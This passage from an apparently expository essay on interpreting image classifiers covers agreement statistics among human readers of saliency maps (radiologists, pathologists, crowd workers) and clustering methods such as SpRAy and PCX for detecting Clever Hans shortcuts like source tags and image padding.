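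Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance agreement to groups of more than two readers by counting the pairs who agree. If seven of ten people call an explanation useful and three do not, then 21 + 3 = 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 53%. The calculation averages this share over all items and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group gave each answer.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

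$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing answers and different readers for different items. Researchers can also choose to count a near miss, such as scores of 4 and 5, as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

### Radiologists describing an AI system's maps

Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, tested 36 radiologists with an average of 11.5 years of experience at a radiology conference in December 2019. The radiologists looked at 20 lung-screening CT scans, ten with cancer and ten without. An AI system had already classified the scans, 15 of them correctly.

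A program made the maps by occlusion. It masked one small block of the scan, recorded how much the system's malignancy score changed, and repeated this across the whole scan. The blocks that changed the score most when masked got the warmest colours.

For each scan, the radiologists saw the slice where the map was brightest, both with and without the colours. They drew rectangles around the highlighted areas and described them in the terms they would use in a report. Gandomkar and colleagues collected 1,009 of these annotations. They grouped nearby rectangles into 41 areas, merged words with the same meaning, such as "small" and "tiny", and compared the main labels, such as "nodule" or "vessel". Only 5 of the 41 areas (12%) received the same main label from everyone who annotated them.

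Unanimity is a strict test for a group this large. Each area received about 25 annotations on average. If every radiologist independently had a 92% chance of choosing the usual label, all 25 would choose it only about 12% of the time. So readers who rarely disagree could in principle produce the headline figure.

The radiologists' average agreement was lower, at 72% for healthy scans that the system had classified correctly and 66% for those it had misclassified. For scans with cancer, it was 70% and 50% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Gandomkar and colleagues did not correct any of these figures for chance. Nearly all the areas with almost perfect agreement were blood vessels, and one was at the diaphragm or a rib. The radiologists therefore agreed most about normal anatomy and less about the spots that might be cancer.

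Some of the disagreement probably arose because readers saw only one slice of each CT scan. Radiologists normally scroll through the whole stack of slices, and on a single slice a vessel seen end-on can look like a small round nodule. The study also used only 20 scans, and nobody described the same areas without a saliency map.

The radiologists also knew how the AI system had classified each scan, which could have influenced their descriptions. Three of the areas were in healthy scans that the system had misclassified as malignant. The radiologists used words that suggest cancer, such as "spiculated" and "lobulated", more often for these three than for the other areas in healthy scans. Gandomkar and colleagues suggest that the system's output may have biased the radiologists towards a false alarm. But the areas may have looked malignant, which would also explain the system's mistake. Gandomkar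 and colleagues propose asking radiologists to label areas before and after they see the AI output, which would help separate the two explanations.

The task was also easier than interpreting the model, because the radiologists only had to name what was under the bright colours, not say which of its properties had affected the malignancy score. Even if all 36 had called an area a nodule, the score might have depended on the nodule's size, its edge or the tissue next to it.

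### How much do radiologists disagree without a map?

Radiologists also disagree about ordinary images. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) studied this disagreement on 1,100 chest X-rays without saliency maps. Six American board-certified radiologists from a pool of nine read each X-ray and judged whether it showed each of six findings. Duggan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha because the readers varied from image to image.

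Agreement between individual radiologists was highest for fractures and enlarged hearts, both with an alpha of 0.51. It was 0.44 for airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung), 0.37 for a collapsed lung, 0.23 for fluid in the lungs and 0.18 for nodules. Raw agreement was much higher, above 70% even for findings with an alpha of about 0.3, because most X-rays were negative for any given finding.

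Duggan and colleagues traced the disagreements to three causes. Sometimes one radiologist missed something, such as a subtle fracture. Sometimes everyone saw a faint mark but disagreed about whether it was real or important enough to report. And sometimes they agreed that something was there but disagreed about what it was, for example whether a cloudy area was infection or fluid. All three causes led to disagreements about nodules.

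A saliency map could reduce disagreement about where to look, since it draws every reader's attention to the same place. Readers must still decide whether a marked area matters and what to call it. This fits the lung-screening results, where radiologists gave different names to areas the map had marked.

So a good part of the disagreement in the lung study probably came from the images. Subtracting one result from the other can't show how much, because one study used free descriptions of CT slices and the other used yes-or-no answers about X-rays. A better control would ask the same radiologists to describe the same areas marked with a plain outline, without the AI system's verdict. If they disagreed just as much, the colours and the verdict would not be the cause.

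The source of the disagreement matters less to someone trying to understand the model. An investigator who writes that a model "responds to nodules" relies on someone's judgement that the bright patches are nodules. If experts disagree about that, the description of the model is unreliable even if the map is perfectly faithful.

### Ten people judging chains of facts

Low agreement also occurs outside medical imaging. In *SALKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions with help from a knowledge graph, a database of facts that link concepts. For the question "What would you put in a teakettle?", one path through the graph links "teakettle" to "water" because a teakettle is a kind of thing used for water. They used attribution methods to score how much such paths, or the whole graph, contributed to the model's answer. The explanations were therefore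 short chains of linked words rather than pictures or ordinary prose.

Ten people then judged how useful each path was for reaching the model's answer, on a scale of 0 (definitely not useful) to 2 (definitely useful). In one experiment, they judged three randomly chosen paths from each of 46 graphs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.21. In another, they judged the paths with the highest, middle and lowest saliency scores for each of 50 questions, and kappa was 0.13.

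These values may slightly exaggerate the disagreement. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores, so it treats a 1 and a 2 as disagreeing as much as a 0 and a 2. Krippendorff's alpha can give partial credit for close scores and might have come out higher. "Useful" is also vague, and some people may have scored whether the path was true while others scored whether it would persuade them.

The average scores hardly depended on saliency either. Paths with the highest saliency scored 1.09, those in the middle 1.22 and those with the lowest 1.06. Chan and colleagues argue that a weak match with human judgement does not make an explanation poor, especially when people hardly agree with each other. This seems right, because the ten people were judging plausibility, and a faithful explanation can be implausible, as the source tags on the horse pictures were. But the same argument means that human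 approval does not prove an explanation is faithful.

### Maps made by people and maps made by attribution methods

How well people can read a map also depends on which method made it and what is in the picture. Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) with 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. They blacked out everything except the most important 5% of each photograph.

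The researchers chose that 5% in four ways. One used the eye movements of 25 people, recorded in an earlier study, and another used the outlines those people had drawn around the areas they considered most relevant. The other two applied the attribution methods Grad-CAM and XRAI to a neural network trained to recognise scenes. XRAI divides the picture into regions and scores them with integrated gradients.

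New participants saw a word such as "lighthouse" for one second, followed by the visible part of a photograph, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. In the first experiment, wrong words could come from any other category, so it was often enough to notice that a patch was obviously not a desert. In the second, which had 24 participants, a wrong word always came from the most similar category. A patch of lighthouse might follow "windmill", for instance. The percentages of wrong answers in the second experiment were as follows (guessing would give 50%):

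| How the visible 5% was chosen | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| Drawings | 4.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 |

Participants did worst with Grad-CAM on lighthouses and windmills, but they recognised rooms as well from Grad-CAM's patches as from the areas people had chosen. With XRAI the pattern was nearly reversed. Müller and colleagues looked at the patches to see why, and found that Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse and hid the top, which is easier to recognise. XRAI tended to show chair seats, table legs and windows, which could belong to almost any room. When 32 of the participants later rated how well each patch represented its category, their ratings followed much the same pattern.

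This experiment measured errors, speed and ratings rather than agreement between readers, but it suggests that agreement varies from one set of saliency maps to another. If people agree about Grad-CAM maps of offices, a researcher can't assume they will agree about Grad-CAM maps of windmills. Individual readers can also differ greatly. In the first experiment, one participant got 40 to 45% of the indoor scenes wrong with three of the four kinds of patch, while nobody else got more than 15% wrong.

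The experiment also doesn't show that people understood the network, because recognising a scene from a small piece of it is different from knowing why the network assigned its label. Müller and colleagues also gave the patches to the network. Its results largely matched people's on which attribution method worked better for which scenes, but differed on the patches that people had chosen, so areas that are informative to people are not always informative to the network.

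Even what people find important depends on how researchers ask. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people recognised scenes from fewer pieces when an attribution method had ranked the pieces than when other people had. Müller and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, suggest that people who rank pieces by hand put the main object first and leave out the surroundings, although the surroundings help others to recognise the scene. This is a problem for anyone who treats a human-made map as the right answer when scoring a model's map.

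### High agreement in medical papers from 2026

Some recent medical papers report much higher figures. Triqui and Kaid-Slimane (2026), in *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment*, trained a network to distinguish two neighbouring categories of breast density on mammograms that radiologists often disagree about. Density is the proportion of fibroglandular tissue compared with fat. Two radiologists independently judged how well the bright areas of Grad-CAM maps matched the relevant tissue in 100 randomly selected cases. The kappa between their judgements was 0.82.

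They then discussed their differences and agreed that 54 maps were fully aligned with the tissue, 31 partly aligned and 15 not aligned. If each radiologist had used the three grades in about these proportions, a kappa of 0.82 would mean they initially agreed on about 89 of the 100 maps.

The readers agreed closely, but there were only two of them, and one was a co-author of the paper, which Triqui and Kaid-Slimane acknowledge as a possible source of confirmation bias. The question was also narrow. Both density categories contain fibroglandular tissue, so two radiologists can agree that a map highlights this tissue without knowing what the network used to tell the categories apart.

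Triqui and Kaid-Slimane also report a kappa of 0.85 between the maps and the radiologists' consensus, with exact agreement of 87%. These figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that only 54 of the maps were fully aligned. Calculating a kappa between a map and a radiologist requires some rule for turning the map into a rating. They compare the 0.85 with published kappas for radiologists grading breast density, which range from 0.58 to about 0.90. But those radiologists weren't judging whether a heatmap was in a sensible place, so the comparison doesn't show that the network performs at an expert level.

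In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three pathologists, each with more than ten years of experience, reviewed heatmaps for 100 images of gastrointestinal tissue, together with the network's outlines of the tissue types. For each image, they said whether the areas the network had marked were "consistent" or "inconsistent" with the structures they considered important. On average, they answered "consistent" 86.4% of the time.

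This figure is the rate at which pathologists endorsed the maps, so it doesn't show how much they agreed with each other. Three pathologists could each endorse 86% of the maps and reject completely different ones, as the two readers in the lesion example nearly did. Feng and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79, but they describe it as agreement between the experts and the model. That kappa can't have been calculated from the endorsements alone, because if the model is counted as answering "consistent" every time, observed and chance agreement are both 0.864 and kappa is zero.

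Feng and colleagues report that the pathologists disagreed on about 12% of the images, mostly ones with blurred tissue boundaries or overlapping tissue types. We can use this to estimate roughly how well they agreed with each other. If one of the three pathologists dissented on 12% of the images, two of the three pairs disagreed each time, so the average pair disagreed on 8% of the images. With chance agreement of about 0.76, kappa would be roughly 0.66. If each pair instead disagreed on 12% of the images, kappa would be about 0.49. Both values are respectable but well below 0.79.

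Experts in these studies often endorse the maps at high rates. Gandomkar and colleagues mention a study by Kermany and colleagues in which experts confirmed that occlusion had found the most clinically important area in nearly 95% of retinal scans. One likely reason is that the expert sees the map first and only has to decide whether it makes sense. A broad patch of colour over a tumour will usually make sense to a pathologist, even if the model relied on something else inside the patch. In a stricter test, experts would mark the important areas before seeing the map, and researchers would then measure the overlap. This would reduce the map's influence on the experts, but it would still measure only plausibility.

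The high and low figures are compatible, because thirty-six radiologists who describe an area in their own words can disagree in many more ways than two or three experts who choose between a few fixed answers. None of these experts had to say what the network had learned, which is the judgement investigators usually want from a map.

### What agreement can prove

When two readers give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreements set a minimum error rate even if nobody knows the right answers. In the example with the lesion maps, the two readers disagreed on 16 maps, so they made at least 16 errors in their 200 judgements, an average error rate of 8% or more. This assumes that the answers conflict, and free descriptions that differ may not. One radiologist might write "nodule" and another "round opacity" about the same spot, and both could be correct.

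No similar calculation gives an upper limit on the errors. The two readers might both have been wrong on all 84 maps they agreed on. If a hundred people saw heatmaps of horses in bridles and all wrote "head", they would agree perfectly, but the classifier might still be using the bridle. People share a visual system and a language, and experts also share training, so they are likely to have many of the same expectations.

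Readers have agreed on a wrong answer in cases where the right one was known. The online workers Kim and colleagues tested tended to make the same mistake about the captions on pictures of cabs. The thirteen men who examined the horse Clever Hans also reached the same conclusion, and none had noticed the questioner's head movements.

Saliency maps from networks with random weights could help measure how much of readers' agreement comes from shared expectations. These networks have learned nothing, so if readers consistently agreed on what one had learned, their agreement would have to come from the photographs or from shared assumptions. Agreement on maps of trained networks would then be evidence of what they had learned only to the extent that it was higher.

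Measuring agreement also does little to reveal the coverage problem. Researchers normally give every reader the same maps, so if a cue appears in one picture in a hundred, ten readers who examine the same twenty maps will probably all miss it.

Discussion between readers can raise agreement without settling who is right. In the study by Duggan and colleagues, two separate panels of three radiologists read each X-ray and then discussed their disagreements anonymously online. Two rounds of discussion resolved 88% of the disagreements within the panels. Sometimes this clearly helped, as when a dissenting radiologist measured a heart's width against the chest and convinced the others, who had judged it normal, that it was enlarged. For nodules, however, the two panels' verdicts agreed no better after discussion (an alpha of 0.33) than when each panel had taken a majority vote (0.37). On one X-ray,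 radiologists within each panel disagreed about whether a lung had collapsed. After discussion, one panel decided that it had and the other that it hadn't.

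## How does clustering explanations replace reading them one by one?

A clustering program compares all the maps with each other and groups similar ones, so a person inspects a few groups instead of thousands of single maps. This removes the need to choose which maps to look at. Adding more readers does little for the coverage problem, because someone still has to make that choice.

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), in the 2019 paper that described the horse classifier. The source tags had been visible for years in a widely used set of photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that people missed them because experience had directed their attention to the objects the photographs were meant to show. SpRAy's grouping step uses only the scores in the maps, so it gives high scores in a corner of the image as much weight as high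 scores on the horse.

### From maps to a graph

SpRAy first computes a saliency map for every image of one class, using layer-wise relevance propagation. The reader no longer picks examples, and doesn't have to name a feature in advance, as concept activation vectors require. In principle, this addresses both forms of the coverage problem.

A person still chooses the attribution method. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, describes SpRAy as three steps: explain each image, normalise the maps, and cluster them. It notes that occlusion or integrated gradients could supply the maps just as well. The choice matters because clustering can't correct maps that misrepresent the model. Maps from guided backpropagation, for example, can depend so little on the trained weights that clustering the maps might only group the photographs by their outlines.

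Next, SpRAy shrinks every map to the same size. The Fisher vector classifier accepts photographs of any shape, so its maps also vary in shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20 × 20 grid over each map and added up the scores in each cell, turning each map into a list of 400 numbers. On a photograph 480 pixels wide, each cell is 24 pixels wide, so if the same tag is bright in two maps but a few pixels apart, the same cell will usually be bright in both. The grid determines how close two bright patches must be to count as the same place, which a reader would otherwise judge by eye. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.

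SpRAy clusters the maps rather than the photographs because the aim is to sort the classifier's decisions, and similar photographs can lead to quite different decisions. For example, a photograph of a brown horse in a green field and one of a grey horse in an indoor ring might both have a source tag in the lower left corner. The photographs would differ in almost every pixel, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps of them would both be bright in that corner. Erasing the tag from the first photograph would barely change how it looks, but its map would lose the bright corner. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse photographs instead of the maps for comparison, the groups followed the colours and composition of the scenes. The tag covers too few pixels to have much effect on how similar two photographs are.

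The program then decides which maps are alike. It measures the Euclidean distance between each pair (the square root of the summed squared differences between their cells) and links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if map } j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of map } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Map $j$ can be one of map $i$'s nearest neighbours without the reverse being true, so Lapuschkin and colleagues linked two maps if either was among the other's nearest neighbours. The result is a graph, a set of points joined by links. For a class of 1,300 images, the program compares 844,350 pairs of maps. No reader could compare that many pairs or apply the same standard of similarity to all of them.

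Someone still has to choose $k$. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of maps, which gives 8 for 1,300 maps when rounded up. *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč and colleagues, 2019), the preprint of *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used 10 because smaller values broke the graph into too many pieces and larger ones made little difference. The choice limits how small a separate group can be. With $k = 10$, every map is linked to ten neighbours, so a group of ten or fewer maps must link to maps outside it. A cue that appears in one picture in a hundred gives 13 maps in a class of 1,300, which is only just enough to form a separate group.

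Links can also vary in strength. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a version that scores the similarity of neighbouring maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the strength falls with distance. Identical maps get a link of strength 1, and maps at a distance of $2\sigma$ get about 0.14. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried using the distances between neighbours instead of all-or-nothing links, and the results were very similar.

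### Counting the groups

A reader sorting maps by hand would have to decide how many groups there are. SpRAy estimates this number from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how the maps link up. Let $W$ be the matrix of links and $D$ a diagonal matrix containing each map's degree, the total strength of its links. The ordinary Laplacian is $D - W$, and SpRAy uses a normalised version:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2}(D - W)D^{-1/2}$$

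The normalisation makes it possible to compare classes with different numbers of images.

Suppose a class has five maps. Maps 1, 2 and 3 are bright on the horse and all link to one another. Maps 4 and 5 are bright on a source tag and link only to each other. The horse maps have degree 2 and the tag maps have degree 1, so

$$L_{\text{sym}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

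The next step is to find the eigenvalues of this matrix. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some list of values $x$, not all zero, satisfies $L_{\text{sym}}x = \lambda x$. The list $x$ is called an eigenvector. Here the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.

The two zeros correspond to the two groups. The reason is that, for any list $x$ with one value per map,

$$x^\top L_{\text{sym}}\, x = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\left(\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2$$

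where $d_i$ is the degree of map $i$. If the eigenvalue is zero, the left side is zero, so every term on the right must be zero too. That means $x_i/\sqrt{d_i}$ has to be the same for any two linked maps. It can't change within a group, but it can differ between groups that have no links to each other. In the example, this allows two independent eigenvectors, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). *Robust spectral clustering using LASSO regularization* (2020) states the general result, which is that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected pieces in the graph.

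After the two zeros, the eigenvalues jump to 1.5. A jump between successive eigenvalues is called an eigengap. Because this one comes after the second eigenvalue, it indicates two groups.

Real maps seldom separate so cleanly. *A Spectral Graph Approach to Discovering Genetic Ancestry* (2009), which uses the same mathematics to find groups of people with shared ancestry, notes that the similarity between groups is rarely exactly zero. Even a weak link between map 3 and map 4 connects all five maps and leaves only one zero eigenvalue. But the second eigenvalue stays close to zero, so the gap survives:

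| Links between horse maps and tag maps | Eigenvalues | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1.50, 1.50, 2.00 | After the second |
| Map 3 to map 4, strength 0.1 | 0, 0.06, 1.48, 1.50, 1.96 | After the second |
| Map 3 to map 4, strength 1 | 0, 0.35, 1.30, 1.50, 1.86 | After the second |
| Map 3 to maps 4 and 5, strength 1 | 0, 0.50, 1.50, 1.50, 1.50 | After the second |
| Every map to every other, strength 1 | 0, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 | After the first |

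With $k = 2$, each tag map's second neighbour must be a horse map, so both tag maps could link to map 3. In that case, the gap still indicates two groups, but map 3 has two links to the other horse maps and two to the tag maps, so the graph no longer determines which group it belongs to. If every map links to every other, the gap comes after the first eigenvalue and indicates a single group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the same effect with four sets of random points centred two units apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the sets don't overlap and four eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4, the sets overlap a little, but the gap after the fourth eigenvalue is still clear. At 0.8, there is no obvious gap. Von Luxburg explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) that the eigengap usually works well for distinct groups, but its results are ambiguous when the data are.

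So the eigengap saves the reader from counting the groups mainly when the number is fairly obvious. Otherwise someone has to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by looking at the eigenvalues. The genetics paper proposes a more objective rule, which counts a gap as large enough only if it exceeds the 99th percentile of gaps in simulations without real groups.

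Once the number of groups is set, the program assigns each map to one. It places the eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues side by side as columns, so that each row gives the position of one map in a new space, called the spectral embedding. In the example without links between the groups, if each eigenvector has length one, maps 1 to 3 are all at (0.58, 0) and maps 4 and 5 are both at (0, 0.71). An ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, can easily separate the two groups.

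Delzer and Bender observe that Lapuschkin and colleagues don't say why they chose spectral clustering over simpler techniques. They suggest one reason might be that spectral clustering can also find irregularly shaped groups, which k-means handles badly when applied directly to the maps.

### What the reader still has to do

Finally, a person looks at the groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues also use a technique called t-SNE to draw a scatter plot in which similar maps lie close together, but this is optional.

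SpRAy still needs a person to interpret its output. The program produces eigenvalues and a group number for each image. Someone then has to look at the images and maps in a group, decide what they have in common, and write down, for example, that the classifier detects a source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues' claim that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction" is therefore too strong. Elsewhere in the paper they call the method semi-automated, which is more accurate.

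The projection problem can therefore return here. When a whole group of maps is bright around a horse's head, the investigator still has to choose between the head and the bridle as the explanation, just as with a single map.

### Ranking a thousand classes

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so a person can examine the eigenvalues for each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images. A reader who examined only some of the classes would have the same coverage problem as one who examined only some of the maps.

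Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to deal with this. To save computing time, they calculated only 32 eigenvectors per class, which takes about a fortieth of the work of calculating all 1,300. They also introduced the separability score, τ, which measures how sharply a class's explanations fall into separate groups.

To calculate it, they divide the spectral embedding of a class into $K$ groups and apply Fisher discriminant analysis. This statistical technique finds the direction along which the groups are furthest apart compared with the spread inside them. Along that direction, the separability of one clustering is

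$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x_i \in c_k}(x_i - \mu_k)^2}$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th group, $\mu_k$ is its mean and $\mu$ is the mean of all the maps. The numerator measures how far apart the groups are, and the denominator measures how much the maps vary within them.

Suppose four maps lie at 0, 2, 9 and 11, and the algorithm puts the first two in one group and the last two in another. The group means are 1 and 10, and the overall mean is 5.5. The numerator is 4.5² + 4.5² = 40.5 and the denominator is 4, so $R$ is about 10.1. If the maps were at 0, 2, 3 and 5 instead, the numerator would be only 4.5 and $R$ would be about 1.1.

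$R$ also depends on the number of groups. Dividing the maps at 0, 2, 9 and 11 into three groups raises it from 10.1 to 31.4, although the maps haven't changed. Anders and colleagues don't choose a single number of groups. They calculate $R$ for many clusterings, with between 2 and 30 groups in the preprint, and take the average:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

where $\mathbb{K}$ is the set of clusterings. Nobody has to decide how many groups each class has, but someone still has to choose the range, and should use the same range for every class if the scores are to be comparable.

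Anders and colleagues then rank the classes by τ and start inspecting at the top. The ranking replaces the reader's own view of which classes look suspicious with the assumption that a suspicious class is one whose maps form sharply separate groups. This is a sensible place to start, but legitimate strategies can also produce separate groups, as when a classifier recognises some ships by their sails and others by their bows. Anders and colleagues treat a high τ only as a sign that a class may contain a Clever Hans strategy.

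The score can also help the reader decide which group within a class to look at first. Anders and colleagues recalculate τ several times, leaving out a different group each time. The group whose removal lowers τ the most contributed most to the separation.

### Clustering at inner layers

A pixel map shows where the important parts of a picture are. If a watermark appears in a different place in each photograph, the maps may have little in common even though the network is responding to the same thing each time. Anders and colleagues therefore also cluster the relevance scores at inner layers of the network, which layer-wise relevance propagation already computes as it works back to the pixels. They expect deeper layers to represent a feature in much the same way even when its appearance in the picture changes, so clustering these scores could reveal groups that the pixel scores miss.

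Another reason, given by Delzer and Bender, is that features can overlap. Suppose a network relies on background texture in some photographs and on an overall colour cast in others. A heatmap might mark the same pixels in both cases. But in a deeper layer, one channel (a set of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places) may respond to the texture and another to the colour, so clustering can separate the two strategies.

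Someone still has to choose the layer. Anders and colleagues calculated τ at the input and at several inner layers, and the layer with the highest score varied from class to class. Always using the highest-scoring layer for each class would automate the choice, but a strategy that forms a less distinct group might be easier to find at another layer.

Clustering at inner layers also makes the groups harder to interpret. Delzer and Bender point out that people can't read the scores of deeper layers as pictures. The reader may get a group of photographs that the network processed similarly, without a map showing which part of each one mattered. The photographs can share an object, a background, the lighting or a camera angle, and the reader has to decide which of these explains the group. So this technique may help with the coverage problem but leave more room for projection.

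### Other ways to measure similarity

Another way to handle features that move around is to change how the program measures the distance between maps. Suppose each map has its total score of 1 in a single cell. The Euclidean distance between two such maps is √2 whether their bright cells are next to each other or in opposite corners.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this. It measures the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving scores between cells, where work is the amount of score moved multiplied by how far it moves. The distance is 1 if the whole score moves to the next cell and 15 if it moves 15 cells.

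The preprint by Anders and colleagues uses a related measure, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares only the distances between bright points within each map. Two maps that each have two equally bright points five cells apart therefore match, even if the points are in different corners or at different angles. Anders and colleagues keep the brightest pixels in each map, as many as it takes to account for 99% of the total score.

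Anders and colleagues consider the Euclidean distance reasonable for watermarks or padding at the edge of an image, which have a fixed position. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance suits shapes that can appear anywhere, but it might group a watermark with an unrelated patch of the same shape. The reader no longer compares the maps, but whoever selects the distance partly determines which cues the clustering can find. An investigator who expects only watermarks might choose a distance that finds little else.

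GEBI, a variant described in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020), reduces the data to fewer dimensions with Isomap, then clusters each map together with its photograph. Including the photographs brings back the visual similarity that Lapuschkin and colleagues had left out. This may produce groups that are easier for people to describe, but two photographs with the same source tag could end up in different groups because their scenery differs.

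The researchers also set the number of groups to four, based on earlier experiments. With this setting, the original SpRAy produced two main groups and two small ones with 14 and 4 images. A reader shown four groups may assume that the model has four strategies, although the researchers chose the number.

### Clustering concepts instead of pixels

Other methods cluster scores for concepts, which are features the network represents internally, such as a colour or a texture. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues introduced prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), partly to reduce the need for "possibly biased" human interpretation.

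In PCX, each neuron or channel in a chosen layer counts as one concept. The program adds up each channel's relevance over all positions in the image, which gives one number per concept. If a channel responds to source tags, it can therefore get the same score whether the tag is on the left or the right. For each class $k$, PCX then describes the resulting lists of numbers as a Gaussian mixture, a combination of several bell-shaped clouds of points:

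$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

where $\nu$ is the list of concept scores for an image, $\mu_i^k$ is the centre of cloud $i$, $\Sigma_i^k$ describes its shape, and $\lambda_i^k$ is its share of the class. Each cloud represents one strategy. To illustrate it, PCX shows the training image closest to the centre, so the reader doesn't have to choose a typical example.

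PCX can also compare a new prediction with these strategies. Dreyer and colleagues use flamingos as an example. Suppose that the typical scores for the concepts "feather", "red colour" and "water" are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and that a new photograph scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The network relied on feathers as much as usual, on red less (−0.3) and on water more (+0.3). If the new scores are improbable under every cloud, PCX flags the prediction as an outlier. Without this check, a reader would have to judge from memory whether a map looks normal for its class.

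People still set the number of clouds in PCX, and they still name the concepts by looking at the images in which a channel had the highest relevance. Calling a channel "feather" can be wrong in the same way as saying that a bright patch on a map represents a horse's head. The images might also share a colour or a curved outline, and a reader who knows that the class is "flamingo" will probably think of feathers first.

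*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also arranges the images of a class by concept scores, so that images the model classified with similar strategies are close together even if they don't look alike. It adds two measures to help the reader choose which concepts to examine. Prevalence is based on how often a concept is the most important one for an image, and a concept counts as reliable if it is very likely to lead to a correct prediction. A concept that is common but unreliable is an obvious one to check for faults. However, a Clever Hans strategy can be highly reliable on the data it came from. For example, if source tags appeared only on pictures of horses, a concept for source tags would count as highly reliable.

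PCX originally worked only on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) extended it to networks that outline flooded areas or draw boxes around cars in drone photographs. They computed concept scores for each outline or box, so a photograph with ten detected cars produces ten explanations. They then clustered the explanations from one layer of each network, using four groups for cars and ten for floods.

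Heydari and colleagues then described the groups in words, for example calling two of them white and dark passenger cars and three others linear flood structures. The algorithm had only grouped similar lists of scores, and people wrote the descriptions after looking at examples. Someone could test the car descriptions by changing the colour of a car in a photograph and checking whether its scores move to the other group.

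## What has clustering found that readers missed, and what does it miss?

The best evidence that clustering can find something readers miss is a single case from 2019, in which SpRAy showed that a network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding around the picture. In later tests with known cues, SpRAy found most of the simple, fairly common ones, but it often failed on rare groups and complicated cues, even when the researchers knew what they were looking for.

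### Source tags and padding

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on both classifiers they had compared on PASCAL VOC. For the Fisher vector classifier, it sorted the horse pictures into four groups. In one group, the maps were bright on a horse and rider, and in another they were bright on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of riding. In the other two, they were bright on source tags, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. SpRAy probably separated these two groups because it fits every picture to the same square grid, which stretches the tags differently in upright and wide pictures.

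The clustering result was a useful check rather than a discovery, because people reading individual heatmaps had already noticed the tag and confirmed its effect by cutting and pasting it. So readers do sometimes find an unexpected cue without clustering.

Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the tags had gone undetected for almost a decade. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the two classifiers scored almost the same on horses (an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network). But layer-wise relevance propagation only appeared in 2015, so for most of that time nobody could have used it to make heatmaps. The delay is therefore better evidence for using heatmaps than for clustering them.

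The aeroplane case is stronger evidence for clustering. It concerns the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers resized each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating its edge pixels. Aeroplane photographs usually have sky at the edge, so their padding was mostly plain blue.

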